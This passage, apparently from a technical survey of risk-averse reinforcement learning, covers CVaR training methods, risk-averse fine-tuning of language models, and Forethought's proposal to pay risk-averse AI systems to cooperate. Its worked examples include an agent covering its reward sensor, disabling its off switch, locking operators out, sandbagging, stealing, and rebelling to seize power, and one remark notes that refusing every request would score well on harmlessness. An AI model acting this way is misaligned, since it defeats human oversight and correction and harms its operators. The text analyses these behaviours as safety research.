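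Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the equivalent formula for CVaR. Let f be the density of the return and v its VaR, so that the CVaR is (1/a) × ∫ z f(z) dz, taken over returns up to v. A change in θ alters the density inside the tail and also moves the boundary v. But the tail must still have probability a, so the two effects on its probability cancel. With primes for derivatives with respect to θ, this means v′ f(v) = −∫ f′(z) dz. Substituting it into the derivative of the CVaR gives

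gradient of CVaR = (1/a) × ∫ (z − v) f′(z) dz = E[(G − v) × ∇ log p(run), given G ≤ v]

In practice, the agent sorts a batch of runs by return, uses the quantile at level a as its estimate of v, and averages the expression over the runs at or below it. The constant subtracted from the return can no longer be chosen freely. Tamar and colleagues show that applying the ordinary policy gradient to the worst runs can produce an arbitrarily large error, because that method ignores how the boundary moves as the policy changes.

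In one experiment, an agent learned to play Tetris by maximizing CVaR at level 0.05, with extra points for clearing several lines at once. It scored lower on average than an agent trained for expected reward, but higher in its worst games. It avoided building deep wells, which earn many points if the right piece arrives but raise the stack if it doesn't. At level 0.01, with 200 runs per batch, only the worst two runs counted in each update. Importance sampling, which draws bad runs more often and reduces their weight to compensate, more than doubled the speed of learning at that level.

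### Blindness to success

Learning is slow because few runs fall in the tail. Worse, the tail may exclude the runs that show how to improve.

Suppose that in the two-stage problem at a = 0.4, the agent plays Safe after a win and gambles with probability q after a loss. It should learn to gamble, because always gambling after a loss gives a CVaR of 4.5 and never gambling gives 4. But while q is below 0.4, the worst 40% of runs include only unlucky gambles, which end at 0, and Safe choices, which end at 4. Lucky gambles end at 12, so they fall outside the tail and don't raise the CVaR. An agent that starts with q below 0.4 therefore learns never to gamble, because the CVaR falls as 4 − 2.5q until q reaches 0.4 and only then rises, as 2 + 2.5q.

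*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this "blindness to success". In the paper's guarded maze, an agent receives a reward of 16 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, up to a total of 32. The shortest route crosses a zone where, in 20% of runs, a guard reduces the agent's reward by an average of 32. This route has the best mean return, but a longer route around the guard has the best CVaR at 0.05. During training with the ordinary CVaR gradient, the agent took the longer route in up to half of the runs in a batch, but none of those runs fell in the worst 5%. In most batches, the agent reached neither the guard nor the goal in the worst runs, so they all had a return of −32. G − v was therefore zero for each of them, and the agent stopped learning.

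Larger batches do not help with such ties. Suppose a quarter of the agent's runs share the lowest return, the level is 0.05, and each batch has 400 runs. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of escaping the tie within a million training steps is then below one in ten million.

The CeSoR algorithm has two parts. The first starts the training level at 1, so that the agent initially maximises the mean, and lowers it steadily to the target over the first 80% of training. The second chooses harder training conditions, for example a guard who appears more often and charges more. It finds the conditions under which the agent has recently done badly, draws them more often, and reweights the runs to match the original conditions. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original conditions, in case the dangerous ones change as the agent learns. If the sampler could draw exactly from the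 tail, it would reduce the variance of the gradient to a fraction a of its original value, which would make up for the discarded runs.

The agent learned the long route through the maze only when training combined the harder conditions with the gradual schedule. With the harder conditions alone, it still failed to learn from successful episodes, and with the gradual schedule alone, it learned the short route.

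The second test was a driving game in which the agent follows an erratic car that brakes hard with probability 0.002 at each of its 20 decisions. At level 0.01, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines'. The risk-neutral agent, which maximised mean return, had rare accidents that CeSoR's agent avoided, but it still did better on CVaR than the agent trained with the ordinary CVaR gradient. In the third test, on server allocation, the ordinary CVaR agent always ran eight servers, while CeSoR's agent ran five and added more when demand surged.

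CeSoR's main limitation is that the designer must control some of the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with recorded data.

### Methods that learn from every run

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the runs but counts any return G above a cap C as C. The agent then maximises the average of min(G, C), which gives the best CVaR policy if C is that policy's VaR. This is the running-total method with a fixed threshold, and its per-step reward is the undiscounted form of the one used by Muni and colleagues.

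In a harder version of the guarded maze, where the penalty for each step never stops, return capping found the long route in all six runs. A CVaR version of PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, found it in two of six. The plain CVaR gradient never reached the goal.

The correct cap is unknown in advance, so the algorithm estimates it from the agent's recent VaR and keeps it above a chosen minimum. Mead and colleagues usually set this minimum a little above the result of doing nothing, which is not always high enough. In the two-stage problem at a = ½, an agent that starts with "Always Safe" can still get stuck there, as it can with threshold tracking. A high minimum can also fail. In both of their mazes, starting from the theoretically correct cap worked badly, probably because the agent settled on the short route before exploring the long one.

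CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail, and dynamic programming can optimise a quantile using all the data. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, therefore add a quantile gradient to the CVaR gradient. They updated the policy after every 20 episodes, which leaves two in the tail at level 0.1. Over ten training runs in a similar maze, their method settled quickly on the cautious route, whereas return capping did not always find it. They have not proved that the quantile part converges.

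Luo and Delage also tested the method on Lunar Lander, with a noisy bonus for landing on the right-hand side. Only their agent landed on the left almost every time. But the bonus averaged zero, so landing on the left didn't reduce the expected reward. Mead and colleagues had added 70 points for landing on the right, so that avoiding the noise meant accepting a lower expected reward. The maze is therefore better evidence, because caution there means taking a longer route. Luo and Delage also restrict the agent to Markov policies, which may exclude the best policy.

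### Checking a finished agent

A rising training score is weak evidence that the tail has improved. A designer can check the finished agent in five steps.

1. Estimate the CVaR on fresh runs. Designers often save several versions of an agent and keep the one with the best validation score, as Greenberg and colleagues did. The winner's score is partly luck, so it needs a new test.

2. Calculate a confidence interval. If b is the estimated VaR and N the number of test runs, the standard error of the CVaR is roughly the standard deviation of max(b − G, 0) divided by a × √N.

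3. Run a risk-neutral agent and a simple cautious rule, such as doing nothing, under the same conditions. The new agent should have a better tail than the first and get more done than the second.

4. Train at several levels and test each agent at all of them. An agent trained at 0.1 should be the best one at 0.1. This can fail, as it did in Moghimi and Ku's Lunar Lander experiment.

5. Change the conditions. Make the guard more common or the car ahead brake more often, and see how fast the tail deteriorates.

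The second step often shows that a test was far too small. Suppose again that one run in 200 loses 1,000 and the others end at 0, so the CVaR at 5% is −100. With 1,000 test runs, the standard error is about 45. Reducing it to 10 takes about 20,000 runs.

The formula also fails when no disaster occurs in the test, because the estimated CVaR and its standard error are then both zero, and resampling the same runs gives zero again. A better rule is that after N runs without a failure, the probability of failure could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs it could be 0.3%, and if a failure gives a reward of −1,000, the CVaR at 5% could be as low as −60. If the designer can trigger the dangerous condition, it takes fewer runs to test the agent under that condition and multiply the failure rate by how often the condition occurs.

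### Common failures

An agent that refuses to act can score very well on its worst outcomes. In a betting game where each bet wins with probability 0.8, Mead and colleagues found that the plain CVaR gradient at level 0.2 learned to bet nothing. In the original guarded maze, an agent that stands still has a better CVaR than one that takes the short route, because its step penalties stop at 32. The signs of this failure are a narrow range of returns close to the do-nothing result and a low rate of finished tasks.

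Gambling when behind is harder to notice because it can be optimal under the criterion. Under CVaR, an agent that can no longer reach its threshold maximises its mean remaining return, however wide the spread. The overall return distribution does not show this, so the designer has to sort decisions by the running total at the time, or start the agent with a large artificial loss and watch what it does.

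If a disaster never occurred in training, the agent's worst returns are mild and nearly identical, and the estimated tail worsens abruptly once a test includes that disaster. Running the same simulator more times will not reveal the problem if the simulator cannot produce the disaster.

Some failures come from the training method, and averages can hide them. In a driving task, two of the eight CVaR-PPO runs in *Return Capping* never learned to reach the goal. The paper omits these runs from its main graph to give a more representative baseline, but includes them in an appendix. They matter to someone who plans to train a single agent, because that run could also fail.

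### Fine-tuning language models

Developers commonly fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, without moving too far from its starting point. The usual objective is to maximize the average score, so many good responses can outweigh a rare harmful one.

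*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) adapts the gradual schedule from CeSoR, in which training starts with whole batches and slowly narrows to the lowest-scoring responses. In one task, GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse training. The standard deviations over three training runs were 0.37 and 0.51, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The improvements on two toxicity tasks were large compared with the variation between runs.

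The paper reports that the risk-averse model had a higher average reward than ordinary RLHF across all prompts. However, perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to ordinary text, worsened from 44.3 to 47.4. These tests measured the average response to difficult prompts, not the worst responses to each prompt.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the worst responses by calculating the CVaR over possible responses to each prompt, then averaging over prompts. They also trained a model that takes the CVaR level as an input, so a user can change the level without retraining. The table shows results for Pythia-70M, a very small model, averaged over five training runs. Higher scores are better, and the last row shows the adjustable model set to the CVaR level used in the test.

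| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Positive sentiment, worst 20% | Positive sentiment, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Trained at level 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained at level 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On harmlessness, training at 0.1 was better at both levels, so caution had no visible downside. But the harmlessness score does not measure helpfulness, and a model that refused every request could do well on it. On sentiment, training at 0.1 raised the worst fifth from 0.29 to 0.66 and lowered the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79.

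The sentiment figures cannot all be right. For the model trained at 0.9, Liu and colleagues also report averages of 0.49 for the worst 40% of responses and 0.69 for the worst 60%. The responses between these two levels would have to average 1.09, but the score is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. The trade-off plausibly runs in the reported direction, though its size is doubtful.

Averaging CVaR over prompts can also hide rare prompts that produce bad responses. Suppose one prompt in 100 always produces a response that scores −10, and all other responses score 0. Each prompt's CVaR then equals its mean score, so the average is −0.1 at every level. If the designer pools all the responses before computing CVaR, the CVaR at 1% is −10. Pooling is better when the danger lies in unusual prompts.

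Two other approaches avoid choosing a single tail level. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* constrains the whole distribution of harm by requiring the trained model to exceed each harm threshold no more often than a reference model does. It reports fewer safety violations than training that limits only average harm, with competitive helpfulness. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) samples low-reward responses more often, so the model gets more training on rare failures. Its method resembles CeSoR's sampler but searches for bad responses instead of bad conditions.

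All of these experiments concern text quality. Training a language model to be cautious with money or other resources is a separate problem.

### Rewarding the best of many attempts

In search and discovery, bad attempts may cost almost nothing. A coding model can write several programs, run tests on each, and submit the best. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) trains models for this use, with the objective

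max@k = the expected highest reward among k attempts

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected best reward over k attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. The dual power measure instead takes the expected worst of n runs.

An objective of this kind favours policies whose results vary between attempts. A certain reward of 4 is better than a 10% chance of 12 on a single attempt, but the best of four attempts at the gamble averages about 4.1. Similarly, a model that solves every problem 30% of the time has a lower average success rate than one that always solves half of its problems and never solves the others, but its pass@8 is 94% rather than 50%.

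If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the gradient of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. With k = 8, a small increase in p raises pass@k about 90 times as much on a problem the model solves 5% of the time as on one it solves half the time. Training on pass@k therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves, whereas ordinary training can improve the average by making the model more reliable on problems it already handles.

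*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that pass@k approximates best-of-k performance when the reward model is reliable. If the reward model is unreliable, choosing the highest-scoring attempt also selects for the largest overestimates. Best-of-k selection also requires failed attempts to be harmless. A coding agent can reasonably take risks with drafts in an isolated test environment, but if it runs eight commands on a live database, choosing the best one afterwards does not undo the other seven.

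## Deciding what an agent should be cautious about

An agent can cause harm for three reasons. It may have bad luck, as when a fair gamble ends at 0. It may know too little about the world and mistake an unfavorable gamble for a fair one. Or its reward may be wrong, so that people dislike the results that earn the most. Risk-averse criteria address bad luck directly, since they depend on the spread or the tail of the return distribution. They give some protection against ignorance. They do little against a wrong reward, because an agent can be certain of a high return on the wrong measure.

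### Errors in the agent's model

CVaR protects against ignorance through its worst-case formula, in which an opponent may make outcomes up to 1/a times as likely. Chow and colleagues extended this formula to problems with many steps. Their opponent multiplies the probability of each transition by a factor, and the product of the factors along any run may not exceed 1/a. The CVaR at level a is then the lowest mean the opponent can produce. "Risky only after a loss" has a CVaR of 6 at ½, so it would still average at least 6 if the probabilities changed within that limit. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a training method on this equivalence.

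The result needs a small correction: Chow and colleagues write the factors as depending only on the current and next state, but the opponent must be able to use the whole history. For example, "Always Risky" has a CVaR of about 7.3 at a = ¾, but an opponent who has to treat the gamble the same way after a loss and after a win can lower its mean only to 9.

The budget also has practical limits. Because the opponent multiplies probabilities, an event with probability zero in the model stays at zero. If a robot's model contains no ice, no level of caution will protect it from ice. At a = 0.05, an event that the model puts at one in a million can rise only to one in 50,000, which is still far too low if the true probability is one in a hundred. Small errors also compound. If the model can understate the probability of each transition by 10% over 50 steps, the product can reach 1.1⁵⁰, or about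 117, and a guarantee against such errors requires a level of about a = 0.0085.

Planning against this opponent can give up mean reward without improving the CVaR. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) points out that when Chow and colleagues' method reaches a situation to which the opponent assigned probability zero, it plans for the worst possible outcome from then on. Suppose a win in the two-stage problem were worth 20 instead of 10. Gambling after a win would then end at 20 or 32, both above the worst half of runs, so it would raise the mean without changing the CVaR at ½. The method would still choose Safe. The paper proposes choosing the policy with the highest mean among those with the best CVaR.

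### A wrong reward

Suppose a designer rewards a cleaning robot based on a dirt sensor's readings. The robot can clean the room, with a result that depends on how hard the dirt is to remove, or cover the sensor.

| Plan | Possible returns | Mean return | CVaR, a = ½ | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 8 or 14, equally likely | 11 | 8 | 8 or 14 |
| Cover the sensor | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

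A robot that maximises mean return cleans the room, but one that maximises CVaR at any level below ¾ covers the sensor, because tampering earns reward more reliably. Risk aversion makes the robot's behaviour worse here, and no test of its return distribution would reveal the problem.

Caution can help if the agent is uncertain about the reward itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a robot that can disable its own off switch. A robot that assumes its reward function is correct has an incentive to disable the switch, unless the human is perfectly rational. A robot has a reason to leave the switch alone if it is unsure what people value and treats a press of the switch as evidence about those values.

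*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Risk aversion strengthens the case for asking, since the CVaR at 20% is −30 for booking at once and 0 for asking. But it has this effect only because Rob is already uncertain about what Alice wants, and that uncertainty does not come from the risk criterion.

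The example also assumes that Rob understands Alice's answer perfectly. Neth considers a more confident Rob, who puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking at once then has a mean value of 40, and asking has a mean value of 40.5. If Rob mishears yes as no, or no as yes, more than about 1.2% of the time, booking at once has the higher mean.

### When caution makes an agent more dangerous

There is a reasonable case for cautious agents. Many of the plans people fear from a powerful AI system are gambles that could either win a large prize or fail disastrously, or they depend on untested beliefs. A cautious agent gives up some average return to avoid such plans. It may also prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky bid for power, which is the idea behind proposals to pay risk-averse AI systems to cooperate.

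An agent that is cautious about its return may not seem cautious to anyone else. In the two-stage problem, the best policy under CVaR at ½ gambles only after a loss. If the loss is an accident that the agent has just caused, the operators probably want restraint, but the policy gambles.

People are also a source of uncertainty. Suppose an agent can lock its operators out and finish a task for a certain return of 4, or leave them free to intervene. If they are free, their changes raise the return to 10 in 95% of runs, but in the other 5% they misread the situation and the return is −20. Leaving them free has a mean return of 8.5, so an agent that maximises expected return does that. But the CVaR at 10% of leaving them free is −5, so an agent that maximises CVaR at this level locks them out. Neth makes the related point that agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes prefer not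 to learn something, because the evidence might mislead them. Agents that dislike unknown probabilities can avoid information too. Both kinds of agent may choose not to consult a human at all.

Forethought, a research organisation that favours training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, discusses more extreme versions of this problem in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). An AI system might seize control to prevent catastrophes or to make the long-run future less variable. It might refuse instructions that slightly raise the risk of a terrible future. One that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out fates worse than extinction.

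Forethought's main reply concerns agents with exponential utility, which is bounded above. For such an agent, softening a catastrophe is almost as good as preventing it, and an agent that earns payments can spend them on softening. Let m be the probability that the agent can still receive and spend its payment if a catastrophe happens. The agent then fails to soften only a fraction 1 − m of catastrophes, so it obeys an instruction that multiplies the risk by up to 1/(1 − m). That is a factor of 2 for m = 50% and 10 for m = 90%. If the risk was tiny initially, an instruction might multiply it by 1,000, and the agent would obey only if m were at least 99.9%. Forethought concedes that this leaves the problem partly unsolved and advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints. The reply seems weakest for catastrophes that would destroy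 the means of payment.

More risk aversion is not always safer, either. In another of Forethought's examples, an agent can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With exponential utility and L = 0.01 per dollar, it cooperates. When L is above about 0.07, it steals, because the $10 is more certain.

A designer also cannot assume that a cautious agent will fall back on something harmless. Doing nothing can be dangerous, as when a car stops in the fast lane or a controller leaves a valve open while pressure rises. If the reward includes the resulting damage, a risk-averse agent has a reason to act, possibly drastically. Otherwise, the agent will treat inaction as safe when it is not.

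### Agents that can run out of resources

Some agents seek or avoid risk even though nobody specified a risk attitude for them. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) studies agents that maximise expected total reward but have to stop when their budget reaches zero. If a loss is larger than the budget, the agent loses only what it has left, so it is willing to gamble when it has little to lose. But stopping also forfeits all future rewards, which is a reason to play safe when many steps remain.

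In one of their examples, an assistant's budget is the user's satisfaction, and the user leaves when it runs out. Asking the user for more detail adds 1. A moderate answer adds 10 with probability 0.9 and subtracts 20 otherwise. A very detailed answer adds 10 with probability 0.95 and subtracts 100 otherwise. The means are 1, 7 and 4.5, so the moderate answer is best. But if satisfaction is at 10 and only one exchange remains, a bad outcome can subtract at most 10. The means become 1, 8 and 9, so the agent gives the very detailed answer, even though it could upset the user most.

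Punishing the worst outcome more heavily does not help, because the agent would still lose only 10 if the penalty were 1,000 instead of 100. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest rewarding outcomes that the dangerous action cannot produce. Here, adding more than 8 to the reward for a request for more detail would work. They also suggest having the agent plan over a longer horizon. If a designer controls the training reward, it may be simpler to subtract the full loss when the run ends. The moderate answer then scores higher again, by 7 to 4.5.

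The effect of the horizon is clearest in their coin game. A player starts with $1 and in each round either takes a sure $1 or tosses a coin to win or lose $10. With three rounds, tossing first gives an average final budget of about $6.88, while taking the dollar first gives $6.50. With ten rounds, taking the dollar first is better because an early loss would forfeit too much in later winnings.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave both versions to five language models from 2024 and 2025. All five took the sure dollar in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) tossed the coin, while the other two took the dollar. When the prompt told the reasoning models to answer quickly, they took the dollar too. The researchers describe these results as qualitative. In one transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro limited the loss to the player's budget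 in the three-round game but counted the full $10 in the ten-round game. If it had counted the full loss in both, the sure dollar would have been the best choice in both, so the fact that it chose differently does not show that it accounted for the horizon correctly.

### Whose attitude to risk

If an agent is to have a risk attitude, someone has to choose it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) begins with two diners who agree on how good two restaurants are and on the odds of getting a table at each. One takes a chance on the better restaurant, and the other books the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds could not tell which choice each would want.

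In the laboratory studies that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, most participants were risk-averse (between 56% and 81%, depending on the conditions). But an assistant need not always copy its user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxy agents, which represent a person, from off-the-shelf tools, which only have to produce good results. A proxy agent, such as an assistant that writes emails in someone's name, should take risks as that person would. For a tool, the developer can set the risk attitude or restrict it tightly.

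Copying a user's caution is also ambiguous, because people can be cautious about each decision and about the total, and these preferences may conflict. Suppose a user faces the choice between Safe and Risky 100 times, with independent outcomes. Always choosing Safe gives a total of 400, while always choosing Risky gives 600 on average and falls below 400 in fewer than one run in 2,000. An assistant that copied the user's caution about each choice would poorly serve their preference about the total. Clatterbuck and colleagues make the same point about retirement savings, where a long series of safe investments can leave someone with much less than riskier ones would.

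An agent should defer to its user's risk attitude only within limits set by other people's safety. A self-driving car should not cut across lanes at high speed because its owner likes to drive that way. Developers also have an interest in the agent's caution, since a reckless agent exposes them to legal claims and damages their reputation. They can also see risks that no single user can see. Suppose a million users each accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious loss. If the losses are independent, about a thousand users will suffer one. If the cause is a shared software fault, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all million will suffer one at once. Each user's own return distribution is the same in both cases. Users can sensibly choose the risk attitude where the losses are theirs, within limits that developers and regulators set for losses that fall on others or affect many people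 at once.

### Absolute prohibitions

A designer can set such limits by forbidding some acts outright, however much the agent expects to gain from them. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues that this would help guard against a wrong reward. If an AI system concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is much more likely that its goals are faulty than that the killing is justified. The designer can also forbid interference with the off switch, so the agent need not be indifferent to whether anyone presses it.

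Such a rule gives strict priority to avoiding violations over everything else. Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward can express a strict priority between two rewards, except in degenerate cases, such as when both rank all policies the same way. If the penalty for a violation is finite, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a small enough increase in the probability of a violation.

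Prohibitions are hard to apply when a violation is uncertain. A rule against only those actions that are certain to kill would permit a 99% risk of killing someone, while a rule against any risk would stop the agent from driving to the shops. Barrington proposes that the agent calculate the expected size of the violation and round it. If it rounds to the nearest tenth of a death, a 4% risk of killing one person counts as zero and ordinary benefits can justify it, but a 4% risk of killing ten people counts as 0.4 and remains forbidden unless every alternative is at least as bad. Ignoring small probabilities would treat the two risks alike.

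Rounding lets small risks add up unnoticed. An agent that takes a hundred independent 4% risks of killing someone, each rounded to zero, has a 98% chance of killing at least one person. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the agent uses up its risk allowance. This requires a record of the risk taken so far, much as CVaR requires a running total of reward.

Barrington also describes a man with a revolver that has one bullet in 100 chambers. If the bullet is in the first chamber, pulling the trigger kills a bystander but prevents many other deaths. If it is anywhere else, pulling the trigger only frightens her. Since a 1% risk rounds to zero, he should pull. But if he knew where the bullet was, he should not pull in either case, because he would either kill her for certain or frighten her for nothing. Barrington accepts this result as a natural consequence of having absolute duties.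 It is unattractive in a safety measure because it gives the man a reason not to look in the chamber, and an agent with similar rules could gain permission to act by staying ignorant.

### Pessimistic beliefs

Another approach keeps the criterion but makes the agent's beliefs pessimistic. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world. It collects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across these models.

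This agent is cautious when it doesn't know the odds, but randomness with known odds doesn't deter it. If it knows that Risky in the two-stage problem is a fair gamble, it always plays Risky, because every model gives a mean of 6. Now suppose it assigns 70% probability to fair odds and 30% to a model in which Risky pays 12 only three times in ten. Risky's mean across both models is about 5.3, so an ordinary agent would still gamble. With β = 0.9, the pessimistic agent has to include the worse model, under which Risky is worth 3.6, so it takes the sure 4.

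A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human, who can act on its behalf. The agent defers to the mentor when it thinks the mentor might do sufficiently better than the agent's own worst-case estimate. Over time, the agent matches or exceeds the mentor's performance, and the probability that it defers falls towards zero.

The main safety result is that, with β high enough, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The designers don't have to list these events in advance. The agent considers worlds that match everything it has seen but give no reward once some new event occurs. Past observations are not evidence against such a world, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering it and avoids the event. This also gives some protection against a wrong reward. If nobody has ever covered the dirt sensor,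 the agent will probably not be the first to do so. The protection disappears if the mentor has covered it once, or if the wrong reward favours something familiar, such as flattery.

The guarantee assumes that the true world is among the models the agent considers, and the calculation is intractable in general. The guarantee also covers good events, so an agent this pessimistic would probably leave it to its mentor to try a new treatment first.

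## Training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, published by Forethought in June 2026, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose a way to limit the harm from misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals their developers did not intend. Developers would modify such a system or shut it down if it openly pursued its own goals, so it has little to lose and may try to seize power. To give AI systems something to lose, developers would pay them for their work and let them spend the money much as they like. Developers would also train them to value extra resources less the more they already have. A misaligned system would then prefer a modest but likely payment to a chance of controlling everything.

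The agents in earlier sections were cautious about their return, which is only a score, while the systems in this section are cautious about real resources such as money and computing power. These resources are useful for almost any goal, so the developer can make a system an attractive offer without knowing its ultimate goals. Offering points that the developer controls would be cheaper, but Forethought warns that a system could be cautious about points and still risk everything for some other goal.

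### The price of cooperation

Suppose a system thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing it practically unlimited wealth and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It also thinks that if it cooperates, there is a 51% chance that its developers will pay it the promised x dollars, and that otherwise they will pay nothing. A system that maximises its expected resources would cooperate only if x were at least 98% of the wealth from a successful rebellion.

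Forethought assumes exponential utility instead, written as u(w) = 1 − exp(−Lw), where w is the system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments. Having nothing has a utility of 0, and no amount of wealth has a utility above 1. Rebelling is therefore worth at most 0.5, and cooperating is better if

0.51 × (1 − exp(−Lx)) > 0.5

This rearranges to exp(−Lx) < 0.01/0.51 = 1/51, or

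x > (log 51)/L ≈ 3.93/L

With L = 0.01, the payment has to exceed $393.18, so an offer of $394 is enough. With L = 0.000001 it has to be 10,000 times as large, or about $3.93 million. (Forethought scales up the rounded figure and gets $3.94 million.)

If p is the probability of payment and q the probability that a rebellion succeeds, the same steps give x > (1/L) × log(p/(p − q)).

| Probability of payment | Probability that rebellion succeeds | Payment needed, L = 0.01 | Payment needed, L = 0.000001 |
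|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | $81 | $0.81 million |
| 51% | 50% | $393 | $3.93 million |
| 50.1% | 50% | $622 | $6.22 million |
| 99% | 90% | $240 | $2.40 million |
| 90% | 90% | no sum is enough | no sum is enough |

The payment needed to persuade an AI not to rebel rises slowly as its chances of being paid and of rebelling successfully get closer. If payment is no more likely than a successful rebellion, no amount is enough to persuade it.

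These are present values. If the system discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 equals a permanent wage of about 10 cents a day. For a system that writes 100 tokens (word fragments) per second, that is about 1.2 cents per million tokens, or roughly 0.1% of what leading companies charge for their best models. The $3.94 million equals about $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks could still be affordable for a system that does superhuman work. Forethought recommends paying well above the minimum, in case developers misjudge how cautious or confident the system is. Many copies of a system may run at once, and each needs its own wage if it cares only about its own income.

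The same arithmetic can be used to price a single task. Suppose that solving a safety problem would lower the system's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A misaligned system then has a reason to sandbag, or do the task badly on purpose. The payment y adds utility only if the rebellion fails, so the system does the task well if 0.49 + 0.51 × (1 − exp(−Ly)) > 0.5. With L = 0.01, an offer of $1.99 is enough, whereas a risk-neutral system would require almost 2% of the universe.

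### Why constant absolute risk aversion

Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), represented by exponential utility, is the only kind of risk aversion under which existing wealth never affects a choice. Forethought gives four reasons for choosing CARA.

The AI system's utility has an upper limit because, without one, a large enough prize can always outweigh a better chance of payment. For example, a system with utility log(1 + w) would choose a 51% chance of payment over a 50% chance of a quadrillion dollars only if the payment were at least about $500 trillion.

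But other functions have upper limits too. With utility 1 − 1/(1 + w), a system that owns nothing would cooperate for just over $50, but if it already owned a million dollars, which it would keep whatever happened, it would require about $50 million. Under exponential utility the required payment is $393 in both cases, so the system does not become more willing to gamble as it saves its wages.

The third reason is that trainers can tell which choice to reward without knowing how much wealth the system thinks it has, what it expects to earn later, or whether it counts other copies' money as its own. None of these affects the right answer if they are independent of the gamble on offer.

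Finally, a system with exponential utility has no obvious reason to abandon its preferences when it reflects on them. Exponential utility is a form of expected utility, so it satisfies the independence axiom, whereas CVaR does not. Forethought makes this comparison with rank-dependent utility, an economic theory that weights outcomes by their rank and includes CVaR as a special case. Agents that violate independence can be vulnerable to money pumps, sequences of trades that each look attractive but together leave the agent worse off for certain. An agent with exponential utility is immune to the usual money pumps.

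An agent with exponential utility also stays risk-averse when choices are repeated, as in the earlier example of 100 independent choices between Safe and Risky. With L = 0.2, one Risky gamble is worth a guaranteed 3.0 to the agent. The values of independent gambles add up, so 100 of them are worth about 300, compared with 400 for always choosing Safe. The agent therefore refuses the whole set, just as it refuses each gamble. CVaR at 5% also favours Safe in a single choice, but when the choice is repeated 100 times it strongly favours always choosing Risky, because good and bad luck largely cancel. Thousands of copies of a cautious AI system might agree to gamble together for the same reason.

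These arguments are about an ideal agent. A real system could only approximate exponential utility, though Forethought expects even a loose approximation to be useful. Forethought also admits that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe seems unwise. The preference is consistent, but a system trained on human writing might still come to see it as strange.

### How much caution is too much

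As L rises, a system's choices depend less on how much it gets and more on its chance of getting anything. This is why the agent in the earlier theft example chooses to steal a near-certain $10 once L is above about 0.07. Raising the wage would not change this, since a 51% chance of payment has an expected utility of at most 0.51.

Even in the standard example, with L = 0.01, the system would prefer some larger thefts. A system with a 51% chance of receiving $394 would rather steal anything above about $70 if the theft had a 99% chance of success. Promising a billion dollars instead would raise that threshold only to about $72. A risk-neutral system offered the $394 would not steal less than about $203, so risk aversion makes theft more tempting in this range. Increasing the system's trust works better than increasing the payment. If the system were 99% sure of receiving the $394, it would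 not prefer to steal any smaller sum at the same odds. The 51% figure shows how little trust can deter a rebellion, but it would be a poor target for a developer who also wants to prevent theft.

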